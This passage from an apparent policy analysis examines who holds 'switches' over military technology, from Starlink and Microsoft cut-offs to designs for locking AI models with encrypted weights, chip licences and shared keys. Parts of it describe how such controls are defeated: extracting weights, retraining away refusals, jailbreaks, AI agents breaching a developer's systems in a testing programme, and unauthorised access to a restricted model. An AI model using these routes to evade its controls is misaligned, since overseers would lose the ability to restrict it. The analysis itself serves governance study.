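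Minuteman shows that a user with sole control of the codes can make the lock meaningless and tell nobody. An outside holder would prevent that, but would bring back every objection about the chain of command. A more modest remedy would be an inspector from outside the force, with the right to check that the locks work and the codes are real but no power to grant or refuse permission. Such an inspector could have told McNamara the truth without being able to delay a launch.

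## What suppliers have done when they held the switch

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the nuclear record contains no case of a key-holder refusing permission while an ally was fighting. But in recent years, several suppliers of satellite links, cloud computing and intelligence have withheld their services from militaries that were fighting.

### Starlink off Crimea and at Kherson

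Starlink is a satellite network that provides internet access through small dishes, or terminals. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs it, and Ukrainian forces came to depend on it soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The network identifies and locates each terminal, so SpaceX can refuse service to one account, to an area or to a terminal that is moving too fast. SpaceX therefore has a true kill switch, which Anthropic never had on the Pentagon's networks.

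In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones packed with explosives lost their connection on the way to the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. As Daily Asian Age (2025) recounts, Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk reported that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there. Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. The refusal is well established because Musk himself describes it, but the claim that he shut off existing coverage is not.

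In either version, the result was much the same for the people steering the drones. By Isaacson's corrected account, the Ukrainians had thought that coverage extended to Crimea. If SpaceX had told them where coverage ended, they could have planned a different attack.

After the episode, Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren pressed the Pentagon to explain why Musk, rather than an American official, was deciding when Ukraine could use the network (Fortune, 2023). The United States was not paying Musk for the service when Ukraine made its request, so the Pentagon had little contractual power over him.

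A more serious allegation concerns Ukraine's offensive in the Kherson region that same autumn. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to retake. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) attributes this to three people familiar with the command. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the outage near Beryslav, a town Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle. Five people told Reuters that Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could explain little.

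SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and no document has confirmed the order. The evidence for an outage is better than the evidence about who caused it. If the report is right, Musk cut off a service at Kherson that troops were already using in an attack, which he had not done off Crimea.

### The switch moves to Washington

The Pentagon responded to this dependence by buying Starlink service for Ukraine itself. It confirmed its contract with SpaceX in June 2023 but kept the terms secret. SpaceX had also created Starshield, a version of Starlink for government and national security users that relies on the same satellites. Isaacson writes that this arrangement would let the government, not Musk, decide how the service could be used in Ukraine.

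The United States had renegotiated, but Ukraine still did not control its own access to Starlink. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry asked for American approval, and over $1 billion in funding, to use the network inside Russia. In March 2025 Musk still wrote as if he could shut the network off himself, saying that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and then promised never to do so.

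### A whitelist, then a speed cap

The first Starlink limits of 2026 were meant to help Ukraine. Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals and, from December 2025, used them to guide attack drones on a large scale. On 26 January, one such drone circled over Kyiv for several hours. According to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026), Ukraine responded with speed restrictions and, from 2 February, a whitelist. Ukraine compiles the list of approved terminal identifiers, and SpaceX blocks all other terminals in the country.

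The users wanted this outside control. They knew the rule in advance and decided who got permission, and the supplier only carried out their decisions. A Russian agent still got around the control and registered more than 1,000 terminals.

Ukraine's own military drones were exempt from the speed limit because they had access to Starshield. On 14 October 2026 the exemption stopped working. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that drones began losing their connection above 160 kilometres per hour and that several operations failed. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day, and then rose again. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) states that SpaceX gave no warning.

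The cap hurt air defence as well as attacks. A propeller-driven Shahed, the Russian drone that Ukraine faces most often, cruises at about 185 kilometres per hour. An interceptor limited to 161 falls about 400 metres further behind it every minute. The newer jet-powered drones are much faster.

#### Who ordered it

Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House. They said Pentagon leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed, according to the Reuters report reprinted in The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior Ukrainian official said Washington had told Kyiv the same. Musk wrote that the government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides on any limits. A senior American official replied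 that the president had made no such request, and sources told Axios that the administration had no role, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026).

On 20 October, Hegseth then said that the United States had limited nothing and given no instructions, and that users had to follow terms of service that allowed Starlink to make such decisions (B.T.'s *Hegseth* (2026)). He did not say which term Ukraine might have broken.

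The White House is the more likely source of the cap. It came five days after a meeting in Miami at which American envoys complained about Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries. Trump blamed those strikes for high fuel prices. SpaceX also had little apparent reason to suddenly enforce its terms against an ally of Starshield's biggest customer. But the evidence consists of the timing and statements from anonymous officials, and nobody has published an order.

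Members of Congress tried to find out which official, if any, had authorised the restrictions, but could not. DeLauro and McCollum (2026), two senior House Democrats, asked Hegseth to report within 30 days on who had authorised them and under what authority. Senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but he declined, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Pentagon watchdog refuses bipartisan Senate request to probe Ukraine Starlink outages* (2026). Three years earlier, senators had wanted to know why a businessman was making these decisions instead of an official.

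Ukraine reported full service again on 24 October, but it lasted less than three weeks. Zoria reported the cap's return on 12 November (*The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, 2026). SpaceX told Axios that it had made no change (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said the cap was keeping interceptors from catching Russia's jet-powered drones (Bellini, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*, 2026).

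#### Looking for a way out

Ukraine could not simply leave Starlink, because its European allies had no ready-made alternative to offer, according to *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (The Straits Times, 2026). The European Union is planning its own satellite network, IRIS², but does not expect full service until around 2030. By 1 December, Ukraine was finding workarounds and NATO allies wanted workarounds of their own (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). The damage to the supplier's reputation has therefore spread to customers whose service no one had interfered with.

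### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off part of a military customer's service under its standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The customer could have read this rule beforehand.

On 6 August The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli unit that intercepts communications, was breaking that rule by storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

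Microsoft ran the machines, so it could cut off service, but it had not discovered the breach itself. In May it had announced that a review found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. Even in September its investigators relied on business records, such as accounts and internal messages, because the company had promised not to look at customers' content. A developer that hosts a model for an armed force on similar terms might also learn of a violation from a newspaper.

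Microsoft cut off only particular storage and AI services for one unit. The rest of the Israeli military remained a customer, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for the country. The unit also had seven weeks to prepare. The Guardian's sources said that the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon confirmed this. An unnamed Israeli official told reporters that Microsoft's decision had done no operational harm.

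If those sources are right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but not the surveillance itself. Ending its own part may be all a company can reasonably aim for, and is a good reason for a supplier to stop. But the case is a poor argument for relying on a supplier's switch to protect the people under surveillance.

### The F-35 and dependence without a switch

The F-35 is an American fighter that about 20 countries fly or have ordered. In March 2025, as Trump put pressure on Ukraine, a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that talk of a kill switch in the aircraft was "more than just a rumour", but gave no evidence. The Pentagon office that runs the programme answered that there is no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence said that he had no indication of one and that the F-35 is not remote-controlled.

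No public evidence contradicts these denials. But the Hensoldt spokesman also said that Washington could ground the jets more easily through their mission-planning system, and this worry has a better basis. Foreign operators depend on the United States for several things that wear out or go out of date:

- Spare parts come from a shared international pool that the Pentagon owns and manages.
- Mission data files tell the aircraft's sensors what enemy radars and missiles look like. Most operators get them from laboratories in the United States, and the files lose value as an enemy changes its equipment.
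- Software updates fix faults and let the aircraft carry new weapons. A logistics system, also American, tracks maintenance.

An air force that lost all of these could still fly tomorrow. It would have fewer working aircraft each month, and the ones that flew would recognise fewer threats. Like an AI developer's control over the next version of its model, the supplier's control puts pressure on the user over months but can't stop a mission already under way.

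Some F-35 operators have more independence. Israel negotiated the right to install its own electronic systems and does much of its own maintenance. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said that the aircraft could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone, meaning that its operators could bypass the manufacturer's software restrictions. He did not explain how, and even if he is right, operators would still need a supply of spare parts, such as those for the engine.

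Nobody has cut off an F-35 operator, so governments were reacting to the possibility. Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 of the jets, Portugal's defence minister expressed doubts about buying any, and Spain decided in August 2025 to look at European aircraft instead. Denmark announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more, although Trump had spent much of that year demanding Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. Countries that already had the jets, trained pilots and hangars mostly stayed with the F-35, while those still choosing were freer to act on their doubts.

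### When the supplier is a government

The best-documented cut-off came from a government. On 3 March 2025, three days after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in front of cameras at the White House, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine. On 5 March, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. Washington also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme.

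Trump's envoy, Keith Kellogg, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose with a piece of wood to get its attention. On 11 March Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States lifted the pause the same day.

The pause was a bargaining tactic, and American officials made little effort to hide it. It is the clearest example of what Wei and Shu call withdrawal leverage, though they were writing about companies. The military harm is harder to establish. That month, Russian troops retook most of the ground Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the pause. But the Russians had already been advancing there and had cut into the Ukrainian supply route, so the pause may only have hastened a defeat.

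Ukraine complied and also looked for other sources. France said during the pause that it was sharing its own intelligence, but no European country had anything like the American satellites that detect missile launches. Ukraine was therefore still vulnerable to a cutoff in October 2026. On 13 October, Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) raised the possibility of another pause. Two days later, Livingstone's *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials believed the United States had stopped sharing some intelligence.

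Trump said that week that intelligence sharing continued. Zelensky later said that someone had interrupted it and then "de-blocked" it, according to Reuters' *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says* (2026). In 2025 the Americans had announced what they were doing and what would end it, but this time Ukraine had to work out that something had changed from missiles arriving without warning.

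#### Limits built into rocket launchers

In December 2022 The Wall Street Journal, citing American officials, reported that the Pentagon had secretly modified the 20 HIMARS rocket launchers it had sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range ATACMS missiles, even if Ukraine obtained the missiles from another country. Some ATACMS missiles reach 300 kilometres, while the guided rockets that the launchers could still fire reach about 80. The aim was to reduce the risk that Ukraine would strike deep inside Russia and widen the war. The Pentagon did not confirm the report.

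This kind of modification is a lock in the strict sense, and it works without a link to the party that holds it. Nobody could have switched off a launcher during a battle. Ukraine had possession of the launchers and could perhaps have tampered with them, but it had little reason to try because it had no long-range missiles to put in them.

The Pentagon's policy soon changed, and in October 2023 Ukraine fired its first US-supplied ATACMS. If the report of the modification was accurate, either someone reversed it or Ukraine used other launchers. Meanwhile, Ukraine built its own long-range drones, which it can fly without a foreign government's permission, and by 2026 it was hitting Russian refineries against Washington's wishes.

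### How the cases compare

| Case | Who held the switch | Did it happen? | When the holder decided | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink off Crimea, 2022 | SpaceX | Yes, as a refusal to extend coverage | During an operation | Ukraine stayed; the Pentagon took on a contract |
| Starlink at Kherson, 2022 | SpaceX | Alleged; SpaceX disputes it | During an offensive | Ukraine stayed |
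| Starlink whitelist, 2026 | SpaceX, applying Ukraine's list | Yes | By rule | Ukraine accepted it and ran it |
| Starshield speed caps, 2026 | The US government or SpaceX | Ukraine reports them; nobody admits ordering them | During operations | Ukraine found workarounds and wants a replacement |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Yes | By rule, enforced after a press report | The unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere |
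| F-35 | The US government | No | Not applicable | Most owners stayed; some possible buyers reconsidered |
| Intelligence pause, 2025 | The US government | Yes, and officials confirmed it | During operations | Ukraine met American terms and sought other sources |
| HIMARS launchers, 2022 | The US government | Reported, not confirmed | Before delivery | Ukraine used them and built its own long-range weapons |

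Limits did less harm to operations when the holder set them in advance. Ukrainian commanders could plan around a launcher that could not fire long-range missiles, and the whitelist helped them. The refusal off Crimea and the October cap disrupted missions already under way, when the people running them had reason to expect the link to hold. But users who know a rule beforehand also have time to get round it, as Unit 8200 apparently did.

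Government control of the switch made less difference than one might expect. In 2022 a single businessman decided whether to support an attack, and senators reasonably objected. But the American government has used its own control to extract concessions from Ukraine, once openly and probably a second time without admitting it. Microsoft published its rule, hired outside investigators, announced its decision and cut only the services concerned. By the tests of legitimacy set out earlier, Microsoft did better on fixed rules than the White House, even though a government has the stronger claim to decide. The American arrangements with Ukraine seem to have had no fixed grounds for refusal and nobody with the power to demand reasons.

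The October cap also showed a danger of splitting control between a company and a government. SpaceX ran the network and the Pentagon was the customer, so each could say the decision was the other's. The same confusion could arise if a company hosted an AI model for one government, which then lent it to an ally. A log open to both the user and an independent inspector would at least let them see who gave the order.

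These cases are too few to establish a pattern with much confidence, and they are not a fair sample, because a supplier that never uses its switch doesn't make the news. Several of the most serious claims also rest on unnamed sources.

Even so, the users' responses seem to have depended mostly on what alternatives they had. Unit 8200 could reportedly move its data within days because other companies sell cloud storage. Ukraine stayed with Starlink for four years after the refusal off Crimea because nobody sold anything as good, but it remained angry, looked for substitutes and built what it could. None of the users came to welcome a supplier's discretion over its operations. Ukraine clearly welcomed only one outside control, the whitelist, which worked against its enemy and followed Ukraine's own instructions.

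AI developers are closer to Microsoft's position than to SpaceX's, since several of them sell models of roughly similar ability. If a developer locked a military customer out during an operation, the customer would probably leave as soon as it could move its work to a rival. A developer with no close rival might keep the customer for years, but the customer would be funding a replacement during that time.

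## Whether a lock on an AI model could be made reliable

SpaceX and Microsoft could cut off military users because they ran the satellites or the servers. A developer loses that power once an armed force installs a model on its own computers. An outside holder would need a control that stays with the model or with the chips it runs on. The table compares five places to put a control. Trained refusals and withheld updates are not strictly locks, but they can serve some of the same purposes.

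| Control | What the holder can do | Delay | On an air-gapped or jammed network | What a user with the weights can remove | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Cut off a customer or block a request | Seconds to hours | Fails if the link to the host fails; inside an air gap, the holder's staff must be there too | Nothing, because the user has no weights | In wide use |
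| Encrypted weights with a renewable key | Refuse the next key | Until the current key expires | Runs until the key expires; a courier can bring a new one | The encryption, if the user can extract the weights | Most parts on sale; no known military use as an outside lock |
| Chips that need a signed licence | Refuse the next licence | Until the current licence expires | Runs until the licence expires; a courier can bring a new one | The whole control, if the weights also run on ordinary chips | Proposed |
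| Trained refusals and filters | Choose in advance what to block | None, but hard to change after delivery | Works normally | Both | In wide use |
| Withheld updates | Refuse the next model | Months | No effect on the installed copy | Nothing, but the user can adapt the old copy | Available to any supplier |

### Hosted models

The holder of a lock can act fastest when it hosts the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirms the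 complete shutdown. Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with new guardrails that pass some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied by locking out everyone. In a war, a lock applied that broadly could take a model away from units that had done nothing wrong. The episode also shows that a government can order a company to use its lock, so a developer's lock is less independent of its own government than it may seem.

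A hosted model suits a headquarters with good communications. A ship whose communications were jammed would lose access to the model even if nobody had refused permission. The filters that OpenAI keeps around its cloud model for the Pentagon have the same limit. The user of a hosted model has no weights to tamper with, but can switch to another supplier.

### Encrypted weights

A developer can also deliver the weights in encrypted form and supply the key separately. Most of the equipment for this already exists. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, offers a feature called confidential computing, which creates a protected area that the machine's ordinary operating system cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the feature protects a model's weights while the model is running. A lock built on it could work as follows:

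1. When the machine starts, its hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded.
2. The key-holder compares this record with the software it has approved.
3. If the two match, the key-holder sends a key that works only inside the protected area of that machine.
4. The machine decrypts the weights there and runs the model until the key expires.

On an air-gapped network, a courier could carry the record out and the key back in, since both are small files. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for people to handle such renewal requests by hand. The holder can't stop the model until its current key expires. If keys last 30 days and the holder decides on a random day to stop the model, the wait will average 15 days and could be as long as 30.

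Confidential computing slows a model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a small language model and close to zero for a much larger one. On the newer Blackwell chips, confidential computing also encrypts the links between chips, so it can cover models too large for one chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rated 20 hardware controls by how close they are to use, still described it in April as confined to single chips.

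The lock's main weakness is that the user has the machine. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's main memory, because encrypting them there would slow every calculation too much. Access controls limit which programs can read them. According to the survey, the designers of such protected areas had software attacks in mind, but a military customer also has the hardware in its own building. The encryption would probably stop a thief with a stolen disk or a unit that copied files without permission, but it can't be relied on to stop a state. Once a user has extracted the weights, withholding later keys has no effect, and the key holder may never learn of the extraction.

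Drones need a smaller version of this lock, because an enemy may capture them. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a design in which each device has its own secret key fixed in the chip at manufacture, and the developer encrypts each model's key for one device. Weights copied from a captured drone would not run on another machine. The idea is new, and *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) still called hardware-bound licences for model weights novel in August, four months after *Tessera*.

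### Chips that need a licence

The embedded off-switches described at the start are a more ambitious proposal. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry, so bypassing one block would achieve little. According to Ansari, 10,000 of these blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

ARIA, a British research agency, commissioned work on a different design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security system for AI chips that could enforce more varied rules than an off-switch. A separate processor inside a sealed enclosure would monitor the data going in and out of the AI chip. If someone broke the seal, the system would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*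 (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitting the hardware or changing only the firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip.

Ansari considers off-switches and sealed processors plausible ideas that have no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that timeline, a programme that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even then, a user with an unencrypted copy of the weights could run the model on older chips. A chip lock can control a model only if the weights are also encrypted so that they work on no other hardware.

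Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes built-in kill switches outright, arguing that one would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. The objection is strong against a secret switch that someone could trigger remotely, but weaker against a licence that the buyer knows about and that must be renewed, because an intruder would have no "off" signal to forge. An intruder who could block renewals would still shut the chips down, but more slowly.

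Congress is considering a much milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that companies could use inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents on-site audits as the option for air-gapped data centres. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Representative Bill Foster once planned to go further, telling Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips without an export licence from starting up. Location checks could help to find stolen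 chips, but they would not let anyone veto how an armed force uses its own chips.

### Refusals, filters and updates

Trained refusals and filters work immediately and need no network. Inside an armed force's own system, however, they last only as long as the force wants them. A filter is a separate program that the force can leave out, and anyone who holds the weights can weaken or remove refusals by training the model further. Some users can also get past both safeguards without changing the system, by wording their requests in ways known as jailbreaks. Anthropic has said that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

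Withholding updates, the power the government came to fear most in its case against Anthropic, works because an installed model, though it does not wear out, may meet conditions that its developer never trained or tested it for. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and add that such failures can be hard to detect. A force that moved to a new region would therefore need updates sooner than one that stayed where it was, and it might not realise how badly it needed them.

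Withholding updates is a poor way for a holder to prevent misuse. The old model keeps running for every purpose, including the forbidden one, and makes more mistakes as conditions change. A force that lost updates to a model it uses to choose targets might kill more civilians.

### One act or many

A nuclear weapon can be locked at its detonators, but an AI model has no single path that a lock could block. The chip running the model does the same kind of arithmetic with the same weights for every task, so even a perfect lock on the chip could only allow all uses of the model or stop them all.

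Outsiders can recognise some kinds of computing from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to fool them. Military tasks are much harder to tell apart because they may look identical from outside. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes licences with a budget and an expiry date, both of which a chip could enforce offline. It leaves people to judge whether a use did harm, and says that hardware cannot make that judgment.

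A filter that reads requests has more information to work with, but the purpose is often missing from the text. The June dispute over Fable 5 was partly about a jailbreak, found by Amazon, that let the model write "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a weakness in software. Defenders write them to understand and repair a flaw, but an attacker could use the same program to break in. Axios reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw Amazon's findings, said no fix would leave the model equally useful to defenders. Military requests can be just as ambiguous. An arms inspector and a targeting officer might both ask a model to find every missile launcher in a set of satellite photographs.

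The problem is worse because forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them break the rules. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others would block 99 forbidden requests and 999 permitted ones. About ten of every eleven blocks would be mistakes, and the staff would soon look for a way to turn the filter off.

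This problem has two partial solutions. One is to license a program instead of judging each request. In the *Tessera* design, the device releases a model's key only to software whose identity the developer has approved. A holder could approve a program that only plans deliveries and refuse one that selects targets. This works well for narrow programs but does little for a general chat window, where an officer can type anything.

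The other option is to put the lock outside the model, at a point the forbidden act has to pass through. An autonomous weapon must send a signal to fire, so engineers could block that signal unless a person had approved the shot. For mass surveillance, the nearest equivalent is access to the databases of phone locations and purchased records. Both are closer to Bellovin's mandatory path than anything inside the model. But the armed forces own the weapons and public agencies hold the databases, so a developer has no obvious role in controlling either lock, though the law could give one to a court or an inspector. Even a perfect lock on the firing signal would not stop an officer from approving the model's list of targets without checking it.

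### Several holders

Suppose a designer has solved these problems and must decide how many parties should hold the keys. Each holder is reachable 99 per cent of the time. An intruder or a corrupt insider controls each holder 1 per cent of the time and can then grant permission to someone who should not have it. For now, assume the holders' failures are independent.

| Rule | Permission arrives when it should | Someone can obtain it wrongly |
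|---|---|---|
| One holder | 99% | 1% |
| Both of two holders | 98.01% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three holders | 99.97% | About 0.03% |

If two holders must both agree, permission arrives only when both are reachable, which happens about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). An intruder has to control both, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.01 × 0.01). Compared with one holder, the pair is a hundred times less likely to allow a wrongful release but about twice as likely to be unreachable.

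If any two of three holders can give permission, it fails to arrive only when at least two are out of reach. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, plus 0.01³ for the case where all three are missing, or 0.0298 per cent. The chance that an intruder controls at least two is calculated the same way and gives the same result. Requiring two of three therefore does better than a single holder on both halves of the always/never problem. It also limits the harm an intruder can do by using one holder to withhold permission, since the other two can go ahead, though this means that no single holder has a veto.

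Shared failures remove much of this benefit. Suppose each holder still fails 1 per cent of the time, but half of the failures have a common cause that affects all three, such as a severed cable or a flaw in software they all use. Under the two-of-three rule, permission then arrives 99.49 per cent of the time, and the chance of wrongful release rises to 0.51 per cent, 17 times the earlier figure. If only a tenth of the failures are shared, the chance is about 0.12 per cent, four times the earlier figure. If all of them are shared, three holders are no more reliable than one.

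A holder's average availability can also be misleading in war. A holder who is out of reach 1 per cent of the time is unavailable for about three and a half days a year. In peacetime those days fall more or less at random, but an enemy would try to cut the holder off on the day it attacked. The holders would need separate communications, different software and staff who did not report to the same superior. The force would have to test the arrangement by deliberately cutting links.

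Nobody has built such a scheme for AI. Bellovin notes that cryptographers know many ways to share control of a key, so the mathematics is not the obstacle. Ansari describes a related proposal, in which several governments would have to sign before a large training run could start, as speculative and says it has no prototype. He lists open practical questions, including who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them does not answer.

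### The holder's own security

The 1 per cent chance of a compromised holder was an assumption, and an incident in October 2026 suggests it might be too low. Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through ordinary business software from other vendors and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral was working under a programme that invites outsiders to test Anthropic's defences, though Anthropic says the startup did not disclose all of its testing.

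Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that it had noticed some of the activity and cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that, by the company's account, Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. An unnamed Trump administration official worried that if such a new company could do this, China might soon be able to as well.

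The incident is better evidence about office software than about signing keys, which a careful holder would keep on a machine with no outside connection. But internal messages and personnel records could help an intruder identify the people who use that machine, imitate a colleague or find someone to bribe. Same-day detection, though good for stolen documents, is much less adequate for a signing key, since a thief could produce valid licences within minutes.

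The break-in also shows how several lock-holders could fail together. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, many companies use the business software involved, and Anthropic disabled it until the vendor had confirmed a repair. If three lock-holders all used it, one flaw could expose all three. They might also all switch it off on the same day. If they needed the software to grant permission, this sensible precaution would lock the force out of the model.

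An earlier case was closer to a failure of an actual access control. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, partly by guessing the model's web address. They also used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic saw no sign that its own systems were affected. A lock-holder's security therefore also depends on the security of the contractors to whom it gives access.

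A stolen signing key could permanently defeat the lock on existing chips. In the off-switch design that Ansari describes, the manufacturer builds the key for checking licences permanently into the chip, so the user cannot substitute another key, but the holder cannot replace it after a theft either. Anyone with the matching signing key could license those chips for as long as they worked. Requiring signatures from two of three separate holders would reduce the danger, because a thief would need two keys.

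### When permission does not arrive

Any lock will sometimes lose contact with its holder, so its designer has to choose whether the model then keeps running (fail-open) or stops (fail-closed). Long licences make the choice less stark. *Resourced Authority* separates a slow process, in which people renew a licence, from a fast one, in which the chip enforces it locally. Answering a request must not require contact with the people who issue licences. If a force has a 30-day licence and renews it every week, it will have at least 23 days left when a link fails. But a stolen or misused model may also run for weeks after the lock's holder has decided to stop it.

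A lock can also fail partway. Ansari describes a proposal under which a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired. A job that usually takes a minute would take 100 minutes. A supply officer could tolerate that for a while, but for missile defence it would be equivalent to a complete stop. Missile defence should therefore fail open or have no outside lock, while a system that searches Americans' records can fail closed.

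#### Override with a record

Many military uses fall between those two, and for them an emergency override may be the best compromise. Two officers together could open the lock without the outside holder, for a fixed period such as 72 hours. The system would record who did it, when, and what reason they gave. To keep the force from hiding overrides, the chip could count them in a memory that nobody can reset, and the holder could refuse to issue the next licence until it had seen the count and the reasons.

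An override that leaves a record makes the lock more like an alarm. Commanders would accept it much more readily, because no outsider could leave them without the model in a battle. It would also work quite well against a unit that disobeyed orders, because the unit's superiors would learn what it had done. It would work less well against a leader who gave unlawful orders, because the leader could also order the override. In that case, the record would help only if someone outside the chain of command saw it soon enough and had the power to act.

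Ansari recommends a similar standard for hardware controls in general. He argues that they should make tampering evident, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspections do for nuclear material, but that designers should not promise to make it impossible. That is a sensible aim for equipment that a state itself holds. Frequent overrides would also be a warning. If a unit opened the lock every week, either the rules would not suit its work or the lock would have become a formality, as the Minuteman code apparently was.

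#### Giving permission back

Designers also need a rule for what happens when the link returns. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a weapon that may attack within limits set by its commander. When jamming degrades its navigation or its view of the target, the software rightly withdraws permission to attack. If a single clean position signal then restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching the jamming on and off. The weapon may also flip between permission and refusal, which Oktenli calls permission flapping.

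He proposes withdrawing permission immediately and restoring it slowly. Before permission is restored, good readings should persist for some time, agree with an independent source or come with fresh approval from an operator. Permission should also apply only to the evidence that justified it, so that it lapses if the target track or the model version changes. He wants testers to attack the recovery process, and he would let the waiting time differ between weapons, because a defence against a mass missile attack cannot wait as long as a drone flying near civilians.

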